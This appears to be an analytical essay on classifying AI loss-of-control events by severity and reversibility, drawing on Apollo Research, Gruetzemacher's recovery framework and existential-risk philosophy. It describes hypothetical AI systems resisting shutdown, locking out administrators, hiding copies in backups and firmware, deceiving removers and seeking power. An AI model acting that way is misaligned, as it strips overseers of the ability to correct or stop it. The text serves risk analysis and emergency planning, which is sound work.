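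It is also unclear whether the email assistant belongs above the threshold. Stix and colleagues assumed that it would raise the share of American adults with an anxiety disorder by one percentage point, or 2.74 million people, at $2,305 each in yearly medical costs. If they had assumed 0.2 percentage points, the cost would have been about $1.3 billion a year, and the event's first year would have counted as a Deviation. They call their figure conservative, and the harm would presumably add up over several years. Still, the case crosses the threshold because of a guess about anxiety rates, and the calculation leaves out whether anyone could direct, change or stop the assistant.

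This matters for the irreversibility proposal because persistence is the part of Apollo's scale closest to irreversibility. If severity and persistence rise together, a measure of harm would work just as well as asking whether people can regain control. If they don't, the important cases are the ones where they diverge. Apollo's data can't show which is true because Apollo assumed that the two rise together.

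### What the middle category contains

Cyber Chain Reaction, a scenario from a 2025 blog post by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux, illustrates Bounded loss of control better than the chart does. An AI system for computer security proves very good at preventing incidents, and by 2027 organisations in many sectors depend on it. In 2028 it begins to pursue perfect security. It floods staff with alerts, treats human delay as a risk, and locks administrators out of the systems they run, disrupting government, banking, healthcare and transport. When people try to shut it down, it treats the attempts as threats and revokes more of their access, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl.

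At this stage people have no clear path to regaining control. The administrators who know how to stop the system have lost the privileges needed to do so, and each attempt makes their position worse. Stix and colleagues conclude that the scenario fits both the definition in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* and the broader European one.

People then pull the affected systems offline, which needs no password. The AI system has embedded itself in backups and in firmware, the software built into hardware, so it is hard to remove. Recovery is slow, with too few staff and records that nobody can open, and the United States turns to other countries for aid. Stix and colleagues call this Bounded because regaining control is possible in the end, even though there was no clear path to it. The administrators had no way to regain control safely and without heavy losses, but they still had a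 crude method that meant shutting down much of what they were trying to save.

An event can meet only one of the two criteria, "no clear path" and "impossible to contain", much as it can meet only one of the safety report's 2025 and 2026 wordings. An administrator who had just lost access to a hospital's network couldn't have told whether the event was Bounded or the early stages of a Strict one.

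The classification also relies on a hopeful reading of the scenario's ending. Kalra and Boudreaux leave the country paralysed, with recovery under way but far from complete, and Stix and colleagues infer that people will complete the recovery. That is probably the natural reading, but the same facts would also fit a sequel in which the system keeps reinstalling itself from a backup. The classification depends on foreign aid too. When Stix and colleagues estimated the scenario's cost, they assumed that the disruption stayed within the United States. If every country had bought the same software, there would have been no unaffected country to ask for help.

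To estimate the scenario's cost, they scaled the damage from two hurricanes up to the whole United States. Scaling up Sandy, which hit New York and New Jersey in 2012, gives $1.28 trillion. In 2017, Maria did damage equal to 87 per cent of Puerto Rico's yearly economic output, and the same rate across the United States gives $25.4 trillion. The average is $13.3 trillion. The two estimates differ by a factor of twenty but are only nine points apart on the logarithmic scale, at 82 and 91.

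Hurricanes are a reasonable guide to severity, since both storms closed ports and disrupted healthcare and electricity. They are a strange choice for measuring persistence, because a hurricane passes within days and much of its cost is damage that people spend years repairing. The definition leaves out the cost of repair, which in Apollo's metaphor is the expense of standing the dominoes up again, but measuring persistence by a damage bill includes it.

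The middle category is also very wide. Its upper limit is about 390,000 times its lower one, and it covers everything from anxiety among email users to the deaths of between 2 billion and 2.8 billion people. Stix and colleagues call these events "Bounded" because their total impact on society stays limited, and give the example of two countries that bomb each other while much of the world is spared. A plague that kills a quarter of humanity fits that description poorly. The plague scenario, from a paper by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, also leaves open whether anyone regains control, since the attacking AI system may release further viruses while people develop a vaccine. It counts as Bounded because of its cost and because most people survive, though they might never stop the attacker.

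Stix and colleagues expect further research to divide the middle category more finely, and Apollo Research describes the taxonomy in its summary as "approximate rather than numerically sharp". Approximate boundaries are reasonable in a chart meant to give officials a vocabulary, but they are harder to defend if the degrees acquire legal force, and Apollo Research recommends different legal obligations, standards and responses for each degree.

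### The permanent loss that people survive

The chart leaves out human disempowerment, in which people survive but permanently lose the ability to direct the AI systems that shape their future. Stix and colleagues excluded it because it is so uncertain. Their method would have been hard to apply to it anyway, since every scenario required a monetary value.

Even so, two of the four extinction scenarios used by Stix and colleagues come from writing about disempowerment. The philosopher Leonard Dung defines permanent disempowerment as any condition in which humanity can never again determine its own future, and compares it to what humans have done to chimpanzees, which are still alive. Dung thinks extinction is its most likely form. Joseph Carlsmith calls extinction "one salient route" to disempowering people, which implies there are others. Stix and colleagues treated both scenarios as extinction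 in order to put a number on them. This was defensible, but it left out the possibility that people survive, which only these two of the four scenarios might have allowed.

Gruetzemacher, who builds on Apollo's taxonomy, allows that an irreversible loss of control need not lead to extinction or even catastrophe.

A future in which humanity survives but is permanently disempowered doesn't clearly fit Apollo's scale. Stix and colleagues equate Strict loss of control with extinction in their paper's summary, but treat extinction as only an example in the main text. They also describe existential catastrophe as the point at which humanity loses control over its future "in an absolute sense", which would make permanent disempowerment Strict. However, Strict events must be maximally severe as well as permanent, and a world in which everyone is alive, and perhaps comfortable, doesn't obviously qualify.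 It can't be Bounded either, because Bounded events are possible to contain, so the scale has no category for a permanent loss of control that falls short of maximum severity.

Measuring harm in dollars makes the problem worse, because total output might rise if AI systems ran the economy well and ignored every human instruction. The economic loss would then be zero or less, which the formula can't score, and by cost alone the event would rank below one that lost the price of a box of eggs. Stix and colleagues suggest that later researchers could replace dollars with measures of health or wellbeing. Those measures would better capture the harm to the anxious email users, but people can be healthy and contented even after losing control for good.

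This gap is a more serious problem for separating local from civilizational loss of control than the crude arithmetic. Extinction is obviously irreversible, and a criterion based purely on harm would identify it just as easily. The irreversibility test is useful when people are still alive and it is unclear whether they can ever regain control. Apollo's definitions allow for that case with the words "permanent" and "possible to contain", but its data contain no example that would test them.

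*A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (Apollo Research, 2026) also omits the degrees of loss of control. It traces how AI systems that help to build their successors might escape their developers' control, and it defines loss of control in one sentence, as people having ceased to control an AI system and its effects. The omission doesn't necessarily mean that Apollo has abandoned the scale, because a map of causes has less need to grade outcomes. The definition sets no minimum for deaths or economic damage, so it includes cases where humanity survives without control. It also doesn't require the loss to be permanent, so it includes a loss that lasts only an afternoon.

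## What follows from dividing events into "extremely costly" and "impossible" to recover from?

Classifying events by whether people can regain control makes room for a future in which everyone survives but nobody can direct AI any longer, which has no obvious place on a scale of harm. Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University published a recovery-based scheme for emergency planners in May 2026. Its first level sorts scenarios by whether regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible", the two terms in the 2026 safety report's definition.

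For events that are extremely costly to recover from, people need a plan to stop the AI system, remove the threat and rebuild. For events that are impossible to recover from, the useful work has to happen beforehand, by making society harder to overpower. The paper calls this resilience.

Gruetzemacher does not limit "impossible" to extinction or even catastrophe, so the category includes a world where people live comfortably but have no say over AI. This breadth is hard to reconcile with the paper's reason for adopting the 2026 definition, which was to limit the subject to catastrophic and existential risks. For example, a harmless program that nobody could ever delete would be "impossible" to recover from, while a blackout that killed millions might only be "extremely costly".

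### Adversaries, accidents and three classes

The second level divides only the recoverable scenarios. In an adversarial scenario, an AI system deliberately works against people's efforts to control it. In an accidental one, people lose control without an AI system intending it. For example, AI systems might interact too fast for anyone to oversee, or compete for electricity or money until they exhaust the supply. People might also depend on AI for so long that they forget how to manage without it.

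The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the British Parliament, draws a similar distinction but adds that people could deliberately build a system that is hard to control, either to cause harm or to protect it from interference. In that case the intent is human, and the person behind it could keep helping the system while others try to stop it.

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which automatically separate the systems involved, give people time to investigate, and then reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. An adversary would adapt to a fixed cut-off, so adversarial incidents call for escalation instead. Increasingly senior officials approve increasingly drastic steps and keep every step in force until they verify that the threat is under control.

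Gruetzemacher then sorts both types by how deeply AI is embedded in infrastructure, and by a second measure: capability for adversaries, speed for accidents.

| | Shallow entrenchment | Deep entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, less capable | A nuisance system that resists shutdown but is easy to contain | A swarm of modest self-copying agents, hard to eradicate because they are everywhere |
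| Adversarial, more capable | A newly escaped system that still depends on identifiable computers | A rogue AI that has prepared for countermeasures and may control money or physical assets |
| Accidental, slower | Poor oversight, with a straightforward way back | "Slow capture", in which years of dependence erode skills and oversight |
| Accidental, faster | A failure that spreads too fast for people to intervene, like a financial flash crash | Entrenched systems that reinforce one another and seem to act like an adversary |

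The newly escaped system may be as capable as the rogue AI. The main difference is that the rogue AI has had time to establish itself.

Three severity classes, independent of the first level, describe how drastic a response an incident merits. A Class 0 incident needs only local measures, at most disrupting a single data centre. A Class 1 incident justifies restricting important infrastructure such as networks, and a Class 2 incident justifies an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power.

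According to Gruetzemacher, recovery from an incident in any class can be extremely costly. This is odd for Class 0, which includes events that developers can trivially stop without outside help. In the paper's example, an agent spreads malware from a data centre until someone notices and terminates it. Regaining control of the agent is quick, but the malware may do great damage. The example fits only if "extremely costly" covers that damage as well as regaining control, which stretches the definition.

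The thresholds between classes also depend on how much damage a response would do. Gruetzemacher proposes that a response becomes justified when the incident's damage is roughly as large as the response's. Suppose that shutting down a country's networks would cost $1 trillion, and a runaway AI system has done $200 billion of harm. The shutdown isn't justified, so the incident is Class 0. If the country then builds backups that cut the cost of a shutdown to $100 billion, an identical incident becomes Class 1. A better-prepared country would therefore classify more incidents as serious, even if AI had not changed.

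### Why containment has to outlast the emergency

Containment can leave an AI system intact but unable to act freely. If people then reconnect everything, the danger is nearly as great as before, and the system may have learned from its failed attempt. Gruetzemacher therefore puts a separate step, threat neutralisation, between containing a system and relaxing the restrictions on it.

Removing the threat after an accident may be as simple as disabling the mechanism through which several systems were coordinating. An adversarial system could leave dormant copies of itself behind or deceive the people trying to remove it. It would also have reason to avoid detection, so a few weeks without incident would be poor evidence that it was gone. People could keep the restrictions indefinitely or replace the affected networks and computers, but Gruetzemacher doubts they would do either unless the damage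 had come close to threatening humanity's survival.

According to the paper, recovery can begin before neutralisation is complete, although starting early makes success less likely. For example, a country might restore its electricity while keeping its computer networks disconnected.

Speed is only one measure of a good recovery. Gruetzemacher also asks whether government continues and whether humanity keeps its "strategic optionality", meaning its capacity to change course later. An emergency committee that restored electricity within a week but kept its emergency powers permanently would fail this test. A good recovery also uses lessons from the incident to improve plans for the next one, rather than restoring the old arrangements exactly.

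### How preparation moves the line

In resilience work, experts first identify the scenarios from which people could not regain control, then change the conditions so that regaining it becomes extremely costly rather than impossible. Gruetzemacher draws on work at RAND about physical and mathematical limits that bind even a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people. Planners don't have to outwit such a system if they can make it depend on something it cannot get around. The paper's examples include power stations that people can always shut down by hand, and robots that stop working unless equipment under human control regularly renews their permission to run.

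Losing control of the same AI system could be extremely costly to recover from in one country and impossible to recover from in another. Suppose the system escapes in both. The first country has kept manual controls at its power stations and staff who know how to use them, so its engineers can cut the system's power, though the damage would be terrible. The second got rid of both to save money, and its engineers have no way to stop the system.

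Whether a loss of control is irreversible therefore depends on what a society has built by the time it happens, as well as on the AI system. The line can move in either direction. A country that stops maintaining its manual controls can make an event irreversible without any advance in AI. A developer who promises that a model could never cause an irreversible loss of control is also making a promise about infrastructure the developer doesn't run, such as the world's power stations.

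Gruetzemacher admits that the list of necessary safeguards would be long, that it is unclear who could manage the work, and that many measures would achieve little unless most countries adopted them. This weakens the paper's claim that resilience is politically tractable. One country can install manual shut-offs on its own, but a system running in several countries may not depend on any one of them.

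Whether recovery is extremely costly or impossible also depends on how soon people notice the loss of control. Somani and colleagues had already warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources first. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that detection hasn't kept pace with AI's abilities, and that people can't contain a system they can't detect. Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of the framework and maintains that a response should still work when detection is poor. That seems too optimistic for a newly escaped system, which is vulnerable only briefly. A country could have every safeguard on the list and still lose control permanently because nobody knew when to use them.

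Gruetzemacher hopes that resilience will also act as a deterrent, since an AI system planning a takeover would be less sure of success. But Taylor (2026) argues in *Misguided power-seeking* that training might give models a tendency to seek power for its own sake, and that a model could be excellent at hacking but bad at judging whether its wider plan had any chance. Such a model would go ahead anyway. Gruetzemacher concedes that systems that expect people to replace them soon might also take large risks. Resilience is worth having even if it doesn't deter an attempt, because it may still block the takeover and let people recover.

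### When nobody would pay the price

Suppose engineers could stop a rogue AI system with certainty by switching off a continent's electricity for six months, but no government would ever order it. Under a literal reading of the two categories, this case is "extremely costly" to recover from, because recovery is possible. In practice, the AI system would remain in charge, just as it would if recovery were impossible.

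Gruetzemacher comes close to accepting this. The paper's second form of resilience is food reserves, medical supplies and backup power, which would limit the harm of a shutdown and make leaders more willing to order one. The paper treats this as an indirect benefit, separate from moving scenarios out of the "impossible" group. But if leaders would otherwise never order a shutdown, food reserves can move a scenario out of that group just as a manual switch can.

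The problem is worse when people can't agree to act at all. One of the paper's examples of accidental loss of control is a society so dependent on AI that its members are "unable to collectively decide to shut them off". Gruetzemacher classes this as recoverable and cites Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, as the source of the idea. Yet Kulveit and colleagues describe the possible result as an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence. They expect competition to displace decision-makers who resist handing work to AI, so the people still able to reverse the process would be those least inclined to. A circuit-breaker that can stop a flash crash is also a poor remedy for this kind of loss, because cutting a connection can't restore skills that people lost over twenty years.

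Sometimes the obstacle to recovery is a lack of legal authority. Whittaker, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, summarises a September 2025 report from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which found that the government lacks the powers it would need to intervene in an AI emergency. A minister might know which facility to shut down but have no right to order it. Parliament could fix this by passing a statute, which is far easier than rebuilding a power grid.

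Still, not every unacceptable recovery should be counted as impossible. What people will accept can change within days in an emergency, but that would not supply a missing switch. A planner who reads "impossible" may also not realise that six months of food would be enough to make recovery acceptable. It is more useful to record whether recovery is possible, and then who would have to accept what losses to achieve it.

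### Does "impossible" put an end to planning?

Gruetzemacher writes that scenarios that are impossible to recover from implicitly need no plan for response or recovery. That follows if the label is correct, but planners have to label scenarios involving AI systems that don't exist yet, in a society whose defences nobody has tested against them.

Gruetzemacher argues that very little research exists on managing a loss of control because people assumed that doing so was impossible. The field has focused mostly on prevention and on alignment, the effort to give AI systems the aims that people intend. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, likewise observe that AI safety researchers treated that year's incidents largely as a crisis for alignment.

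A planner who follows the whole framework wouldn't drop the impossible scenarios, since identifying them is the first step towards making them recoverable. Gruetzemacher expects the most progress from studying cases at or near the boundary. The danger is that officials will adopt the two labels without the programme of work behind them. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, confirms that the UK government's AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios. If officials marked one of these "impossible to recover from" and did nothing more, the register would record a weakness that nobody was trying to fix.

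People can also plan for events that are impossible to recover from. If permanent loss of control can range from a dystopia to something milder, they have reason to care which outcome they get. For example, they might be able to keep some farms and hospitals running without AI. Doing so wouldn't regain control, so it isn't recovery in the paper's sense, and the framework doesn't account for it.

### Frameworks that start from causes

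Level 5 of the Institute for Security and Technology's warning scale combines ineffective corrective measures with "limited containment options". Recovery may still be possible with limited options, so the level covers events on both sides of Gruetzemacher's line. That may suit a warning system, whose users have to act before they know which side an event falls on.

Whittlestone and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience propose a new definition in *Misalignment, incorrigibility, and empowerment* (2026). In Gruetzemacher's summary, their framework treats misalignment, corrigibility and empowerment as the conditions for loss of control. In the usual sense of these terms, a misaligned system pursues aims that people didn't intend, an incorrigible one resists correction or shutdown, and an empowered one has the abilities and access to achieve its aims.

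An incorrigible system does not necessarily cause an irreversible loss of control. If it runs on a single laptop, anyone who can remove the battery can stop it. Even a system that obeys every order to stop may be impossible to give up if nobody else can run the waterworks. Conditions such as incorrigibility help people find out how control might be lost and which condition to remove first. To learn whether they could regain control, they also have to examine where the system runs and what depends on it.

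*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) defines loss of control as behaviour that emerges only when a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm and the evasion of monitoring occur together. To measure these causes, the researchers scored models on 29 tasks. The scores reliably predicted how often each model failed in simulated loss-of-control scenarios, though the researchers want more realistic simulations.

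Such a score is available before an accident, which is an advantage over any test that depends on how the accident ends. But it requires a misaligned motive, which excludes most of what Gruetzemacher calls accidental loss of control. The score also depends only on the model, so the two countries in the earlier example would get the same number for their escaped system even though only one of them could switch it off.

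## What exactly must be regained for control to count as recovered?

Gruetzemacher's two categories depend on whether people can regain control, but "regaining control" can mean at least four things. Containment means stopping the AI system from acting further. Removal means deleting every copy of the system and closing every foothold, such as a stolen password or a rented server, from which it could start again. Restoration means repairing whatever the event damaged. Self-direction means that people regain the ability to choose and pursue their own goals.

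All four are usually regained together after a small accident, so nobody has to specify which one they mean, but they may not be regained together after a larger one.

### Four recoveries that can come apart

Suppose a housing association uses an agent to write to its tenants, and the agent starts sending eviction notices to people who owe nothing. Staff suspend its account on Friday, which contains the agent but does not remove it. The letters stop over the weekend but start again on Monday, because the agent had left a scheduled task on an old office computer.

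Removing an AI doesn't restore what it destroyed, either. The library whose agent deleted the only scans of a burned manuscript could delete every copy of that agent and still not recover the scans.

Restoration can also succeed without containment. For example, a clinic's AI agent might scramble the next day's appointments every evening, and a clerk might restore them from a printout each morning. Patients would still see the right doctors at the right times, although nobody had stopped the agent.

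Suppose a city has let an AI system plan its bus routes for twenty years. The system fails badly, so the city deletes it, brings back the old timetable and compensates the passengers. A year later the hospital moves. The council votes to send a bus there, but nobody in the city knows how to fit a new route into the network. The first three kinds of recovery have all succeeded, but the council still can't carry out its decision.

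The opposite happens in a fishing town where a rogue agent ruins the harbour's traffic software. Copies of the agent keep turning up on the town's computers however often people delete them, so the harbour master gives up on computers and directs the boats by radio and flag. The crews can again sail when and where they like, although the software is still ruined and the agent is still at large.

The city has recovered by the test in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, but the town has not. Judging mainly by whether people can run their own affairs would reverse both verdicts. The irreversibility proposal is about humanity's future, so it seems to require that people regain this ability, but most definitions of loss of control describe the state of an AI system.

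### Control as setting and achieving goals

In their detailed account of self-direction, Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably. Goals that would come true anyway, such as the sun rising, don't count, and neither do goals that depend on luck, such as winning the lottery.

Control is held by a particular party at a particular level. In the Replit case, the customer lost some control and the company did not. The reverse can also happen. In one of their examples, a driver steals a delivery company's truck and everything in it. The driver is still achieving the driver's own goals, but the company has lost control of whether its parcels arrive. The company doesn't normally control how each driver takes a corner, and it doesn't need to in order to get the parcels delivered.

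Chin and colleagues set four requirements for being in control, which the heating of an office can illustrate.

- **Setting and resetting goals.** Someone has to be able to choose a temperature, and to choose a different one when circumstances change.
- **A working control loop.** Something has to measure the temperature, decide what to do about it and act, again and again.
- **Enough capacity.** The heater must cope with a blizzard as well as a mild day, and a thermostat that takes one reading a year is useless however strong the heater is. The technical term is "requisite variety", from the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby, who argued in 1956 that a regulator needs as wide a range of responses as the disturbances it faces.
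- **Compatible goals among the parts.** If one manager keeps turning the heating up for comfort while another keeps turning it down to save fuel, the office won't stay at any temperature for long.

Losing any one of the four means losing some control. The city council could still set a goal, but it had lost the capacity to carry it out, and deleting the AI system did not restore that capacity.

This is why, on their account, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. AI can reduce what people are able to do or increase what they have to cope with. Courts, for instance, may face large amounts of fake evidence that is easy to generate and hard to check. If judges can no longer establish the facts, they have lost control of their trials, even though no AI system has taken over the court.

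The payments company Klarna went through a mild version of this. In 2024 it reported that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in a month and was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. Klarna slowed its hiring, and service then got much worse, especially in unusual cases. This happened without the assistant disobeying anyone or seizing anything. Klarna recovered by recruiting people again, which it could do because plenty of people still knew how to do the job.

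Skills may be harder to recover than staff. Chin and colleagues cite randomised trials in which people practised problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. On fractions, they solved 57 per cent of the test problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had the assistant. Switching off the AI revealed the loss of skill but did not repair it. However, the drop was measured just after people lost the assistant and may well be brief, so it is weak evidence of permanent loss.

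The account is weak on recovery. Chin and colleagues let the context and whoever sets a goal determine what is plausible and what is reliable. They also treat giving up an unattainable goal for an easier one as part of staying in control. A jobseeker who stops applying and takes early retirement has sensibly reset a goal. But suppose people who once wanted to govern themselves find that AI systems won't let them, and settle for deciding what to plant in their gardens. They set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so on this account they would seem to be back in control.

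Chin and colleagues give a partial answer. They arrange goals in a hierarchy, with ideals at the top, and count it as a failure when new goals undermine higher ones. By this test, the gardeners have lost control at the level of self-government, whatever they do with their gardens. The test works as long as they still want to govern themselves. If their children never want to, there is no higher goal for the new ones to undermine. Anyone who claims that control has returned therefore has to measure it against the choices people had before the event, rather than the goals they hold afterwards.

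Chin and colleagues state that their framework requires people to control only the things they care about, not AI itself. This suits the fishing town unless the rogue agent could still jam the radios at any time. In that case the crews can sail only because the agent doesn't interfere, and it is doubtful that they achieve their goals *reliably*. For humanity as a whole, lasting self-direction probably requires either some power over the most capable AI systems or some protection from them.

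### A death, an outage and the two-by-two objection

The main objection to the irreversibility proposal is that an event can be local or civilizational in reach whether or not anyone can undo it.

| | Local | Civilizational |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversible** | An agent locks a school's staff out of their computers until the afternoon. | The AI systems that run the world's power, ports and payments ignore all instructions for a week. Engineers then regain control and repair the damage. |
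| **Irreversible** | An agent that runs a hospital's drug pumps gives one patient a fatal dose, and a nurse switches it off. | AI systems take over every government, and people can never again overrule them. |

Irreversible harm can't be the test for whether an event is civilizational. By that test, the patient's death would qualify, and the week-long outage would count as local even though for that week nobody on Earth could direct the systems everyone depended on.

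The table builds on a well-known scheme in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which sorts dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope with it. A terminal harm kills them or irreversibly cripples them, leaving them far less chance of living the sort of life they want. At the personal level, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal car crash is terminal. At the local level, a recession in one country is endurable and a genocide is terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable, and Bostrom calls a risk "existential" only if it is both global and terminal.

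Whether an event is recoverable can depend on the scale. Bostrom counts a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, as endurable at the global level because humanity could eventually recover, though either would be terminal for many individuals and persecuted groups.

A later version of the grid extended the scope axis beyond personal, local and global to effects that span generations. *A New Typology of Risks*, from the technology ethics institute IEET, objects that this mixes space with time. A person can survive a genetic mutation and pass it down the family indefinitely, so a harm can be small in scope and still last a very long time. This supports keeping scope and reversibility separate, as the two-by-two table does.

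Supporters of the irreversibility proposal can easily answer the case of the patient, because their test applies to control and the nurse regained control of the pumps at once. A harder case is an island nation of 300,000 people whose government has passed to AI systems that nobody there will ever be able to remove, while the rest of the world goes on as before. Here control itself is irreversibly lost, but the loss is still local.

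They can handle the island the way they had to handle the weak program that nobody could delete, by counting only control at the highest level, that of humanity as a whole. Chin and colleagues use the *Titanic* to illustrate how a loss moves between levels. The ship could have stayed afloat with four of its watertight compartments flooded, but the iceberg opened five, and the ship was lost. Even then, with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the passengers would probably have reached New York. On this reply, the island is like a flooded compartment, because its people have permanently lost control but humanity has not.

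The reply risks circularity. If the highest level is defined as "the level at which a permanent loss would be civilizational", then a loss counts as civilizational when it is a permanent loss of the civilizational kind, and nobody could use that criterion to classify anything.

A supporter of the irreversibility criterion can avoid circularity by defining the level of control that must be regained without mentioning permanence or civilization. One candidate is the joint ability of the world's governments and publics to decide what AI systems may do, and to change that decision later. People could lose this ability for a week or for good, so whether they have lost it is a separate question from whether they can regain it.

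It is less clear that humanity has such an ability to lose. Chin and colleagues concede that humanity has no central authority, no explicit objectives and no designed control loop, but they think it sometimes behaves as if it had such a loop. Scientists detected that the ozone layer was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the bans allowed the layer to begin recovering. If humanity could no longer do anything like this about AI, it would have lost a real ability, even though no single institution ever held it.

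Avoiding the circularity means that irreversibility can no longer draw the line alone. The level of control is needed to distinguish a loss on one island from a worldwide loss, while irreversibility distinguishes temporary losses from permanent ones. The simple proposal would call even a fifty-year worldwide loss of control "local" if people eventually regained control. Bostrom avoids this problem by classifying the ten-year empire as global and endurable. The fifty-year case could similarly be called a recoverable civilizational loss of control.

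### What philosophers mean by a permanent loss

The idea that permanence sets the worst events apart comes largely from the philosophy of existential risk. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition covers futures such as what Bostrom calls a "crunch", in which human life continues but can never develop into anything greater.

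In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) describes existential catastrophe as getting locked into a bad set of futures, and divides it into three kinds. Extinction leaves a world without humans, unrecoverable collapse leaves a world without civilization, and unrecoverable dystopia leaves "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form".

*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) describes a collapse in which a nuclear war or pandemic reduces a much smaller humanity to subsistence, and advanced civilization never returns. Suppose AI systems fought that war and destroyed themselves along with the power stations and chip factories. Containment and removal would be complete, since no AI would be left to direct or stop, but the survivors could plan little beyond the next harvest. If recovery meant only getting rid of the AI, this existential catastrophe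 would count as a recovery.

Someone can still control an AI after nearly everyone on Earth has permanently lost the ability to direct it. In a case that Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", powerful AI makes a world dictatorship permanent, and only the dictatorship's inner circle knows that it is permanent. The AI may obey that circle faultlessly.

Some permanent losses of control might not be existential catastrophes, because philosophers usually define those by how much value the future loses. Greaves allows that even an AI takeover in which humanity dies out need not be one, if the AI creates large numbers of beings with good lives. Many people would find that hard to accept, so two people could agree that humanity had irreversibly lost control but disagree about whether this was an existential catastrophe. The irreversibility proposal is more useful if it describes only what people can no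 longer do, and not whether that is a catastrophe.

Requiring the loss to be permanent also creates a problem. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves only a slight chance of escape. It seems wrong to deny that this is an existential catastrophe, since people have the same reasons to avoid it. But if they do escape, the loss was not permanent.

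Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose, for simplicity, that a free future is certain before the takeover and is worth 100, and that a future under the regime is worth nothing. Greaves puts the chance of overthrow in a similar case at about 1 per cent. At that chance, the takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 1 (0.01 × 100). If overthrow later becomes impossible, expected value falls from 1 to 0, which counts as a second catastrophe because it removes everything that was left. If people overthrow the regime instead, expected value returns to 100.

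Defining existential catastrophe by the loss of expected value handles a slight chance of recovery well, but an event can then count as a catastrophe even if the world recovers. Greaves describes a sadist who creates and tortures an astronomical number of people before the year 2200, after which everything returns to normal. The loss of expected value could be as great as from extinction, so the event meets the definition. Greaves suggests that requiring permanence could exclude such cases. A test for recoverable control needs that requirement from the start, because without it the test would measure harm rather than whether control can be recovered.

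For practical purposes, a loss is irreversible when the chance of undoing it is small enough to disregard. The term can't require recovery to be strictly impossible. Greaves points out that if humanity's potential were simply the best future still possible, perhaps nothing could ever reduce it, because a random quantum fluctuation could in principle bring back even an extinct species. Someone has to decide how small a chance to disregard. A 1 per cent chance of overthrowing a world dictatorship would matter a great deal to the people living under it, but hardly anyone would call their situation recoverable.

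### By whom, by when and at what cost

A useful claim that control is recoverable has to specify which of the four kinds of recovery is possible and who could bring it about. In the secret lock-in, the dozen dictators could free everyone tomorrow, but none of the billions of other people could ever recover control. Similarly, a company might be able to shut down a model that its customers and their governments cannot stop, and those governments would be unwise to treat the company's power as their own.

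The claim that control can be recovered also needs a deadline. Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe another regime, this one with no chance of escape, that rules for thousands of years until a supervolcano ends it along with the human species. Few arrangements last forever, so "control will return eventually" is close to unfalsifiable, and little comfort to anyone alive now. Bostrom's imagined empire is recoverable with a deadline of ten years but not with a deadline of one year.

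Any assessment of recovery has to include control that people lose elsewhere through the attempt. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a government finds that the AI system monitoring a tense border makes too many errors, and sends in an army while engineers repair the system. The neighbouring state takes this for aggression, and the two move towards war. The original fault was modest and technically recoverable. The government may regain its view of the border but end up in a conflict that neither side can easily stop.

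Suppose an AI system has taken over a country's electricity supply. The claim that the country could regain control is too vague to test. A more useful claim would be that grid engineers could return every power station to manual operation within ten days, with rolling blackouts in the meantime, and without having removed every copy of the system. Officials could test that in a drill and decide whether ten days is soon enough. "Humanity could regain control of AI" is also too vague to test, at least until somebody names the governments, companies or engineers who would have to act.

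## Would breadth, number of systems or duration draw a better line?

Breadth, number of systems and duration would each put some important events on the wrong side of the line between local and civilizational loss of control over AI. They seem more practical than irreversibility because it is much easier to count the people affected or the AI systems involved, or to time how long an event lasted, than to test a claim that humanity could regain control.

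### Breadth, and a fault that spread worldwide in 78 minutes

Breadth can mean the number of people, countries or sectors of the economy that an event reaches, or the money it costs. It is the scope axis of Bostrom's grid. The $1 billion damage threshold in California's SB 53 is a rough measure of breadth, and Apollo's severity is partly one too. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* describes a 2018 scheme for global catastrophes that separates breadth from recovery. Its users record which critical systems an event affects and how the effects spread, then separately record why efforts to prevent or limit those effects failed.

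The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which was not an AI event, shows why the two need to be treated separately. CrowdStrike is a cybersecurity company whose Falcon software monitors computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, it sent Windows machines a new configuration file containing faulty data, which a bug in its file-checking program had let through. Machines that loaded the file crashed. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that files of this type are separate from Falcon's AI detection. The company withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes.

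By then it had reached about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some factories and ports briefly shut down. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) checked whether hospitals' systems were still responding over the internet and detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. The affected services included fetal monitoring and access to patients' scans. A system that doesn't respond over the internet may still work inside the hospital, so the figure is an estimate.

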